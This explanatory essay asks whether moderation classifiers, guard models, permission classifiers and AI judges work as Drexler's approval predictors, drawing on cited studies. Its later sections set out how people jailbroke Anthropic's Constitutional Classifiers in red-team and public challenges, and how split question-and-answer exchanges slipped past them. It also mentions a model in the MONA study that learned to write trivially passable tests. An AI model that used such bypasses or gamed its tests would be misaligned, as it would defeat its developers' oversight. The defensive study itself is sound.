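# Deployed safety classifiers and AI judges as approval predictors: what their record shows

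## What was proposed, and what would count as a working example?

An approval predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates whether people would approve of a given text, plan or action. Eric Drexler proposed such models in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as part of a broader picture of advanced AI that he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). CAIS describes the abilities of advanced AI as a pool of separate services, each performing a task for a client, which may be a person or another piece of software. Much of the writing on AI risk at the time instead attributed the same abilities to a single agent, a program that picks whatever actions best serve its goal.

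LessWrong's short reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. A component of that kind with no goals beyond its task is a bounded service. The standard example is a translation system, which takes in text and returns text. Translating very well may require extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and idiom, but it doesn't require plans about the future of the world. Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *Book Review* that a superhuman Google Translate would still be a translation app, with no goal of taking over the world or even of translating better.

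In Drexler's proposal, generality comes from a service that builds new services. His list of what this would take starts with approval predictors, followed by design services, security specialists, hostile reviewers, and testing before and after release. This process can produce agents but does not depend on them. Part of the appeal is that developers can test a component by itself, as in ordinary engineering. Drexler's example is a model of human preferences, which a tester can examine without wondering whether a larger agent around it has a reason to deceive the tester.

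Drexler concedes that no bright line divides safe services from unsafe agents. Matthew Barnett later objected, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), that Drexler's report overlooked foundation models. Companies now adapt these large general models to many tasks, so a fault in one can carry over to many services. Drexler's more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the basic arrangement. Competing models draft plans, people choose among them with help from AI critics, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and monitors report problems. This structure is supposed to make the system trustworthy without relying on any single component. An approval predictor can therefore make mistakes, as long as the other checks do not make the same ones.

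### Six claims about approval predictors

Sections 22 and 23 of the 2019 report contain the case for approval predictors. Drexler does not number the claims, but the argument divides into six:

1. Machine learning can predict human approval across a broad range of cases, from records of how people have reacted to actions and events.
2. A model that makes such predictions need not carry the risks of an agent.
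3. The predictions can supply defaults and constraints for plans and actions.
4. The model can judge consequences that a plan foresees and intends, but may miss those that nobody foresaw.
5. The model's uncertainty can show when to ask a person, without asking too often.
6. Deployment at scale and public challenges to "fool the AI" can improve the model.

Claim 1 starts from computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that AI systems can learn what people approve of by reading, because most writing is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Drexler adds sources such as news, tweets, advice columns, sitcoms, court records and moral philosophy, and wants the model to learn where people disagree as well as where they approve. Drexler's report came out shortly before GPT-2, an early large language model, and training on text at this scale has since become routine.

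The weak point is that the records contain recorded approval, meaning what people said, clicked or labelled. A planner needs considered approval, which is what the relevant people would say after examining the case properly. Fiction alone contains much approval of conduct that few readers would want from an AI system. The variety of the sources might correct for this, but sections 22 and 23 describe no experiment to test whether it does.

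Because Claim 2 is worded as "need not", one clean example would establish it, and a bad example would not refute it. A predictor receives a description and returns an estimate. Drexler separates development from use, so a deployed predictor does not modify itself in response to its own verdicts. Alexander has two doubts about services in general. Agents might be easier to train, and good thinking might require a system to decide for itself what to look at next, which is already somewhat agent-like. Neither doubt applies much to a model that reads a fixed description and gives a score. The second applies more to a predictor that must open files, or find out who owns an account, before it can tell whether the owner would object.

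Section 26 of the report gives the most concrete picture of claim 3, using engineering design as its example. A model of human concerns helps ensure that the designers overlook nothing important. Predicted approval adds the standard useful features to the design by default, and predicted disapproval removes options with foreseeable and unacceptable side effects. Section 28 discusses the well-known worry that an AI system told to cure cancer might kidnap people as test subjects because nobody had told it not to. Drexler's main answer is to divide the research into many tasks under human oversight. An approval predictor could also handle this case well, since almost any model trained on law and news should give kidnapping a very low score, and the planner could drop the option before a person saw it.

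Kidnapping is an easy case because the objectionable part is in the plan. Claim 4 concerns the harder cases, and Drexler states it as a distinction between predicting approval of events and predicting the events themselves. In symbols, for an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

P(approve | *a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × P(approve | *a*, *o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

An approval predictor supplies only the last factor, so the probabilities of the outcomes have to come from somewhere else. For example, if a plan deletes an old database and nobody knows that the payroll system still reads from it, the predictor may predict approval for a description that everyone believes is accurate.

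One remedy is to add a second model that forecasts the consequences of an agent's actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with agents built on four language models, in digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The agents worked without forecasts, with forecasts as optional advice, or with forecasts that could block an action. In the digital workflows, advice lowered a 100-point score for staying within safety boundaries for two models and raised it for the other two. Blocking raised the score for all four, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but used about six times as many tokens as working without forecasts. It also lowered one model's score for completed work from 85.7 to 77.3. In the household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks that one agent completed safely from 20% to 33%, but lowered another's from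 28% to 21%.

On recorded runs, Zhao and colleagues found that a forecasting model could have fairly high overall accuracy while missing many of the risky steps, and that several models got much worse beyond the first step. The researchers then altered the forecasts given to one agent. When they replaced the real warnings with irrelevant text, its safety score was 3.5 points higher and its completion score 10.5 points lower. When they fully inverted the forecasts, the agent got its highest safety score, 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. At least for that agent, some of the safety gain seems to come from disrupting its work, regardless of the warning's content. So the caveat in claim 4 looks right, and adding a forecaster does not easily remove it.

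Claim 5 depends on a second distinction, between concern and approval. Drexler expects a model to predict what people care about more reliably than what they would decide. A model may be unable to predict whether a hospital would accept a change to a drug trial, but still predict with some confidence that the hospital would want to be asked. The system refers the question to a person when concern is high and approval is uncertain, and can go ahead when concern is low.

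The condition about not asking too often matters in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common response, the approval gate. Fixed rules deny dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and everything else goes to a person. Designers sort actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. Those two properties are a reasonable stand-in for concern, but the gate doesn't estimate approval. It sends a case to a person when no rule covers it, whereas Drexler's version would do so when the model is unsure of the answer.

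Claim 6 combines two sources of improvement. Before release, a crowd-sourcing system would invite people to invent cases that produce wrong predictions, and developers would train on those cases. After release, developers would collect successes, failures, criticism and advice from every copy in use. Drexler points out that each user would then bear only a small share of the burden of running into correctable errors. The argument depends on developers learning of those errors. Their feedback may well be lopsided, because users have good reason to complain when the system blocks a harmless request, but someone who has found a way to get a harmful request through has good reason to keep quiet about it.

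### Where the proposal stops

Drexler cautions that people differ in what they want and also approve or disapprove of one another's preferences, so a model for broad use has to represent both. A single score for "human approval" would hide whose approval it measures.

Drexler also thinks that criteria for approval may be fairly straightforward for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where the classic problems of aligning AI with human values return. He thinks concrete models of what people find acceptable could substantially reduce some of these problems, particularly the risk that a system satisfies the letter of an instruction in a perverse way. A classifier that works well on chat messages or shell commands is therefore evidence about the easier tasks.

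Approval can also be a poor guide to what is good for people. Drexler warns that systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm, and compares them with news that spreads regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. Alexander cites a related worry from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI services may serve measurable targets, such as clicks or profits, better than vague ones, such as real value to users. An approval predictor is an attempt to measure the vague target, but one based on clicks would have much the same problem.

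In the 2019 report, Drexler also suggests considering a spectrum of technology, from methods that existed then to models with superhuman comprehension. Some of the claims about breadth assume the upper end. Failures of a small classifier are therefore weak evidence against those claims, though they are stronger evidence against a company's decision to rely on that classifier now.

### Approval-directed agents

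Drexler refers to Christiano's 2014 idea of an approval-directed agent, which is easy to confuse with an approval predictor. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Approval replaces the agent's goal, whereas in CAIS the planner has its own task and the predictor informs or limits what the planner does. The two can work together: Drexler suggests that a general approval model could help Christiano's agent extend an overseer's judgments to unfamiliar domains. However, an agent that searches thousands of actions for the highest predicted rating will tend to find ones the predictor overrates, while a predictor used as a filter lets an overrated action through only if the planner happens to propose it. That advantage shrinks once someone trains the planner to get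 past the filter.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method at Google DeepMind that also lets approval guide the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for everything that follows from an action. MONA chooses each action *a* in state *s* to maximise

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will prove later. The overseer must not base that estimate on the observed results. In one experiment a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. The MONA agent earned less of the training reward and did better on separate, high-quality tests. The method removes the incentive to set up a trick several steps ahead. It leaves the incentive to make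 the present step look good to the overseer, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A predictor that only returns scores has no such incentive of its own, though the model that it scores may.

### Misses, false refusals and thresholds

To judge a predictor, we need to know the principal, the person or organisation whose approval it is supposed to predict. A miss (a false negative) occurs when the predictor allows something the principal would have disapproved of, and a bypass is a miss that someone causes on purpose. A false refusal (a false positive) occurs when the predictor blocks something the principal would have approved of.

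Most predictors produce a score and block an action when its score is above a threshold. Suppose that higher scores mean disapproval is more likely, and that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of which the principal would disapprove of. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Decision | Principal would disapprove (100) | Principal would approve (9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
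| 0.8 | Block | 70 | 50 false refusals |
| 0.8 | Allow | 30 misses | 9,850 |
| 0.5 | Block | 90 | 400 false refusals |
| 0.5 | Allow | 10 misses | 9,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 prevents 20 misses but adds 350 false refusals. The lower threshold blocks only 4% of acceptable actions, but these are so much more common than bad ones that more than four in five blocks are mistakes. Overall accuracy falls from 99.2% to 95.9%, while a predictor that allowed everything would score 99.0% and miss every bad action. A single accuracy figure is therefore close to useless here, the same problem that Zhao and colleagues found in forecasts of risk.

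A working example of Drexler's proposal would have to keep both kinds of error low at the same threshold, on cases its developers had not seen. A low miss rate alone proves little, as the inverted forecasts showed. The errors would also have to be measured against considered approval, which evaluators rarely have; they usually compare a predictor with labels assigned in advance. People would also have to be able to handle the doubtful cases the predictor passed on to them.

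### The components in use today

Companies now run four kinds of component that do part of this job:

- A moderation classifier scores content against a list of harm categories.
- A guard model screens what goes into a language model or what comes out of it.
- A permission classifier allows or blocks an AI agent's proposed action in place of a human approver.
- An AI judge, which may be a language model or a reward model (a model trained to output a score), grades another model's output.

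None of these systems is the broad model of human approval that Drexler described, because each applies a narrower standard that someone chose for it. A moderation classifier can recognise a threat in a message, but it isn't given a plan to improve or reject. A guard model can block a request or an answer, but it doesn't help decide what the user should get instead.

Permission classifiers come closer, because they rule on actions before the actions take effect. They are also widely used. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that such a classifier would be standard on most of the product's plans. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, shows how such a classifier can work. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and one candidate action, and labels the action allowed,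 unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it returns a short reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. The reason steers the agent a little, but the user still sets the goal and the agent still proposes the alternatives, so the guardrail covers the constraints in claim 3 but very little of the defaults.

Unlike a veto, an AI judge can rank several candidate plans, but it also depends on another model to produce them. When developers then train that model on the judge's grades, the system becomes less like Drexler's separate predictor and more like Christiano's agent.

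## Whose approval do these components predict?

Developers decide what a classifier predicts when they choose its training labels or write its instructions. For an item *x*, such as a message, an answer or a proposed action, there are four candidates:

1. A harm label: P(*L* = harmful | *x*), where *L* is the label that annotators gave, usually after a vote.
2. Compliance with a written policy: P(*x* complies with *T* | *x*, *T*), where *T* is the text of the policy.
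3. One person's recorded decision: P(*D* = allow | *x*, *h*), where *h* is that person's earlier decisions.
4. The principal's considered approval: P(*A* = approve | *x*, *c*), where *c* is whatever the principal would find out by examining the case properly.

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a chat assistant, and a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller would kill an adult. The nurse is caring for a patient who has swallowed too many tablets, but the message doesn't mention this. Annotators who see only the question may well label it harmful, because people at risk of suicide ask the same thing. The hospital's written policy lets clinical staff ask about toxic doses, so the question complies. The ward manager who reviews flagged messages has blocked all questions about overdoses this month, mostly without opening them, so a model trained on those decisions would predict another block.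 The hospital's management, as principal, would approve if it knew about the patient.

Now suppose there is no such patient, and the nurse has recently been off work with depression. The management would want a colleague to call the nurse, and would not want the assistant to supply a number. The first three predictions stay the same because nothing they depend on has changed. Only the fourth depends on *c*, which a classifier that receives just the message cannot access.

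### Classifiers with fixed categories

Moderation classifiers mostly predict harm labels. OpenAI offers developers a free interface, still in service in late November 2026, that scores text and images on 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. Each score is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the content belongs to the category.

Content can belong to a category and still be acceptable. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, though a film site would presumably show it. A refusal to help with something harmful can also trigger a flag, because it discusses the harm. OpenAI therefore advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. For the nurse, the nearest category is self-harm instructions, and its description includes no exception for clinicians.

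The model behind the interface dates from September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its training data combines real-world content stripped of identifying details, labels from expert annotators and artificial examples. Some artificial examples come from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which count as hateful when the subject is an ethnic group and as safe when it is a blanket. Adding 69,000 artificial examples to an earlier version raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 when a classifier ranks every violation above everything else. The 2024 model scored 0.950 for sexual content, but only 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These figures measure agreement with labels under OpenAI's categories,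 so they don't show how often the model would agree with, for example, a hospital's management.

Perspective, a similar service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, is due to close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak.

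Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation rules required only one of these conditions. A rude joke that is unlikely to make anyone leave is therefore toxic under the annotation rules but not under the public definition. Perspective also scores comments without their context, so the same words get the same score between friends as between strangers.

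The score is also easy to misread as a probability. Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a comment in that dataset is toxic. On a forum where 1% of comments are toxic, the odds become 4 × (0.01 / 0.99), or about 0.04, so a comment with that score has only about a 4% chance of being toxic.

Researchers also used Perspective to measure things that it had never learned to predict. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets from the US Congress, in which no threshold gave an F1 score above 0.33 against human labels for political incivility. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, and a perfect score is 1.)

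### What happens when annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by mistakes about the task, ambiguity in the policy and differences in values. All three could arise with the nurse. One annotator might label the question when the instructions asked about the answer. Another might be unsure whether a toxic dose counts as medical advice. A third might think that software should never give out a toxic dose. A majority vote treats all three alike, although better training would help the first annotator, clearer wording would help the second, and the third raises the question of whose values should count.

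In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) measured the disagreement that a majority vote removes, using HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreements. The crowdworkers also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped by more than half.

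Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT, a small, older language model. The standard version learned only the majority label. It matched that label on 80.1% of the unanimous test posts and 57.9% of the disputed ones. A second version learned how the votes had split and did no better. The third learned to predict 106 annotators separately and averaged the results, which gave 82.6% and 54.5%. All three had an overall accuracy of about 69%, which doesn't show how much worse they did on disputed posts.

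Some of the gap is unavoidable. When a panel splits two to one, a randomly chosen member agrees with the majority only two-thirds of the time, so 57.9% is closer to human performance than it looks. Confidence is the bigger problem, because Drexler's claim 5 relies on a model's uncertainty to show when to ask a person. When the standard version wrongly classified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.710. The version that learned each annotator's labels separately averaged 0.495 on such errors. The original votes showed that these posts were doubtful, but training on majority labels discarded that information. Keeping it gave a better signal of when to ask a person but did not improve the model's answers. These results come from one dataset and a weak model, so the numbers may be quite different for current guard models.

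Taking a majority vote also changes how much content counts as harmful. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that helps online communities decide which cases need a panel of moderators. In the dataset it uses, five people rated each comment, and 29% of the individual ratings were "toxic", but only 21% of the comments were toxic by majority vote. The system's model predicted the majority vote more accurately (86%) than individual ratings (82%), partly because the vote left out the dissenters.

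Another approach is to review disputed cases a second time. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) had two annotators decide whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items. They agreed on 85.5%. The 4,032 disagreements went to adjudication, along with 932 cases in which a model's assessment differed from both annotators'. Each item still has only one label in the training data, but for the hard cases that label is a little closer to considered approval.

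### Guard models and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard models fall between the first two targets. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the prompt for Llama Guard 4, which contains a list of 14 harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message from the user or the assistant. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names any categories the message violates. One default category forbids specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Taken literally, it would block the answer to the nurse and much of the help a hospital would want from an assistant. A developer can rewrite the category descriptions, but because the model has already been trained, a new description may change its verdicts less than the developer expects.

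Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels content as safe, unsafe or "controversial", the last being for content that reasonable policies treat differently. Its strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), strict mode fits the labels of one public benchmark better, while loose mode fits those of another. The report's average score uses whichever mode works better on each benchmark. A deployer would need its own labelled examples to know which mode to pick.

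Guard models also disagree with one another. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) ran Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and a third guard on the same requests and responses, and found that they frequently reached different verdicts. Some of these verdicts must be errors, but part of the disagreement probably reflects the different policies behind the models.

Other models take the policy as input, so compliance with it is the explicit target. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this kind. It contrasts them with traditional moderation classifiers, which never receive the policy and infer it from thousands of labelled examples. A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a policy and some content, and the model reasons in writing before it returns a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule about discussing cheats, and a hospital could write one about toxic doses. Developers can also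 use ready-made policies, such as those for teenage users in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

gpt-oss-safeguard is based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments about how a policy applied. A hospital that writes a new rule is relying on the model to interpret it much as those experts would have.

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% on a test that applied several policies at once, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model. An item counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy, so these scores understate accuracy on individual policies. If errors were independent, a model with 86% accuracy on each of five policies would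 score about 47%.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute. It also warns that the written reasoning may not reflect the developer's policy, so a plausible explanation is limited evidence that the model applied it.

Newer guards extend the approach to agents. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of rules and a record of an agent's behaviour, and identifies the rules the agent broke. Its 4-billion-parameter version reached 89.3% accuracy on one benchmark and 71.8% on another. Older guards vary in how well they accommodate custom rules. In the comparisons for *OwlSight* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard could accept a new criterion as its policy and Llama Guard 4 could accept it as a custom category, but Qwen3Guard could only give its general safety verdict.

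A model can be highly accurate without using the policy, because a lot of content is harmful under any sensible rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether a model uses the policy by pairing one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts. The model gets credit only if it is right both times, so one that ignores the policy and gives the same verdict twice scores zero.

### How much does the training policy matter?

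Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured how far existing classifiers depart from a deployer's policy. They had a language model, GPT-5-Nano, apply the policy to about 28,000 prompts and responses from two public datasets. Three off-the-shelf classifiers matched GPT-5-Nano's verdicts between 78.7% and 93.2% of the time.

Sandoval and Topcu correct the classifier's verdicts without changing the classifier. They train a small statistical model on examples labelled under the deployer's policy. The model uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that a verdict is right, and reverses the verdict if that probability is below one half. They train separate models for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because errors in the first are misses and errors in the second are false refusals.

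| Dataset | Classifier | Agreement with the policy | Share of misses caught | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
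| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in all six combinations, by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points. The smallest gain was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, which it was trained on. Beaver had the largest gain, but its false refusals on PKU-SafeRLHF rose almost fivefold.

The correction can also fix ordinary mistakes, so not all of the gain is due to a mismatch between policies. Better evidence of a mismatch comes from a clause that Sandoval and Topcu added to the policy, which makes it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had learned only about harmful content. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of violations they caught was about 12 points lower for the new clause than for the clauses their training covered, and the correction reduced the difference to less than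 two points. WildGuard, whose training already covered the new clause, caught 91% of these violations before the correction and gained almost nothing from it.

"The deployer's policy" here means the policy as GPT-5-Nano applied it, and GPT-5-Nano's labels matched the datasets' human labels only 92% to 93% of the time. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the same corrections against the human labels, agreement fell in two of the six combinations, both of which had started out closer to the human labels than GPT-5-Nano was. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal state, so it suits a model that the deployer runs itself. A hospital with such a model would still have to label examples under its own policy before it could correct anything. The method's estimates can also help detect drift after deployment.

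### Predicting one person's decisions

All of these components apply a shared standard, from either annotators or a policy. The study closest to literal approval prediction is *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, in which Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether a particular user would let an agent share a particular piece of data. They had about 200 people in the US train an imaginary personal assistant by choosing, for each piece of data a tool requested, whether to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it. In some questions, the researchers deliberately included data that the tool didn't need.

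The predictor has two parts. The first uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, to find people who made similar choices and suggest what this user would do. The second is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which is given the most reliable suggestions and the user's past decisions, demographic details and stated views on AI and privacy. It predicts whether the user would allow the request and gives a confidence score.

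With all the available history, the system correctly predicted 85.1% of users' decisions. It allowed 15.2% of the requests that users had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any history and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries. Since 69.3% of the decisions in the data were "allow", a program that always predicted "allow" would have been more accurate than the version without history, but it would have missed every refusal, while that version caught about 69% of them.

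This is mixed evidence for claim 1, that machine learning can predict approval across a broad range of cases. The version without history is the better test of Drexler's idea, because it relies on what a language model has learned about people in general, plus a short profile of the user. Its predictions were informative but far too unreliable to act on. Today's language models are much stronger than o3-mini and might do better, but part of the difficulty is that people with similar profiles want different things, and a model can't tell what a particular user wants from general knowledge and a short profile.

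The 85.1% accuracy was also measured on relatively easy decisions. Wu and colleagues tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers, because they regarded these as instructions an assistant could learn from. When the tool needed the data, fewer than half of the answers were of this kind, and in the remaining cases participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Accuracy also varied between users, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. The system was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests users had allowed.

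Claim 5 says that a model's uncertainty can show when to ask a person, without asking too often. With a strict confidence threshold, the system was right in 94.4% of the cases it decided, but it left 74.1% of cases undecided. Its accuracy on those undecided cases, if it had been forced to answer, follows from the other figures:

(85.1% − 0.259 × 94.4%) / 0.741 ≈ 82%.

High-confidence predictions were wrong about 6% of the time, and low-confidence ones about 18%. But if the system had asked the user about every low-confidence case, roughly four out of five questions would have been about cases it could already predict correctly. The first half of claim 5 holds here, but the condition about not asking too often is not met, at least at this threshold.

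Drexler's version would also predict concern, meaning how much the person cares about the matter. Wu and colleagues did not build such a predictor, but their data suggests that it could help. Participants disagreed strongly about account credentials, driving licence numbers and bank details, and very little about music and hobbies. Although it is hard to predict whether someone will share their bank details, it is easy to predict that they will want to be asked. Wu and colleagues suggest excluding the most divisive types of data from automatic decisions, which would be a crude way to apply Drexler's rule. They did not test how many questions would remain.

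Even a perfect score in this study would only show that the system could predict recorded approval. Participants shared data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed a tool needed it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they realised it was unnecessary. A system trained on answers based on that mistaken belief would learn to share data that many of the same people might have withheld if they had understood the task. Whether a tool needs the data isn't a perfect standard either, because someone may have a good reason to keep a passport number from a booking tool that requires it, and may still withhold it after thinking it over.

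## How do input and output classifiers work, and how often are they bypassed?

Some users of a public chatbot try to trick its safeguards, whereas people who teach an assistant which data to share have no reason to trick it. A guard model therefore has to handle people looking for its mistakes as well as ordinary traffic. A prompt that gets past the safeguards and produces a harmful answer is called a jailbreak.

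Anthropic has published the design and test results of its guard models, called Constitutional Classifiers. It built them mainly to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The 2025 design

The system starts from a written policy, or "constitution", that lists the kinds of content to allow and to block. The policy in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) allows recipes for mustard, for example, and forbids recipes for mustard gas. The rest of the process has four steps:

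1. Claude writes a large number of artificial prompts and answers for every kind of content on the list.
2. Anthropic adds variety by translating these examples into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. To limit false refusals, it adds a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor.
4. In use, the input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer while the model is still producing it. Either can stop the exchange, so an answer may break off partway through.

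These classifiers predict compliance with Anthropic's written policy, or constitution, as Claude interpreted it when it wrote the training examples. The principal is therefore Anthropic, not the user. Anthropic can respond quickly to a new kind of attack by revising the constitution and generating new examples, without waiting for people to label thousands of real ones.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic ran three tests, not all on the same version of the system. The first was a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that produced detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the version they attacked was a prototype that refused too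 many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This is a different version from the one tested for 3,000 hours, although the 4.4% and 3,000-hour figures are often quoted together.

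The third test was a public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counts 339 participants who passed at least one question, and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it judged borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

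The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the answer to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have updated them. The challenge was also harder in some ways, since participants had only a week and Anthropic did not announce the prizes until the third day.

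The results also depend on the accuracy of the grader, which was an AI judge. The research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), includes instructions for a grader of this kind, which checks how many topics from a prepared list an answer covers and whether the answer offers concrete steps. During the public challenge, the grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for one question. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed 0.26% of the results.

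### Why accuracy does not predict resistance

A classifier's error rate on ordinary traffic is an average:

average error = Σ *p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*), summed over all exchanges *x*,

where *p*(*x*) is how often an exchange occurs, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. An attacker only needs one harmful exchange for which *e*(*x*) is 1. The attacker chooses *x*, so it makes no difference how rare that exchange is in ordinary traffic. A prompt that no ordinary user would ever write adds nothing to the average error, and could still be a perfectly good jailbreak.

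A test made up entirely of jailbreaks has a milder version of the same problem. In Anthropic's automated test, 4.4% of 10,000 prompts is 440 successes, and an attacker who knew which ones they were would not bother with the rest. Even an attacker who knew nothing could simply keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

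1 − 0.956¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that handles one type of attack well may block a hundred variations of it. But attackers also learn from being blocked, and once they find a prompt that works, they can often reuse it until the developer changes the classifier.

Training can also leave weaknesses that ordinary tests barely reveal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that several guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, had partly learned to recognise the wording of refusals instead of harm. Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 and WildGuard had similar F1 scores on a standard benchmark, 74 and 76. When Feng and colleagues probed for the weakness, Llama Nemotron newly missed 5.6% of the harmful responses, while WildGuard newly missed 37.7%, more than half of those it had previously caught.

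### The 2026 design

Anthropic's researchers continued to attack the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the design's main weakness was having each classifier examine only one side of the conversation. A harmful exchange could look harmless if the question and answer made sense only when read together.

Disguising an exchange in this way also made the guarded model less capable, so a bypass may give an attacker a much worse assistant than the unguarded model. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the gap between the two attack scores suggested that someone could find other attacks that reduced the model's capability less.

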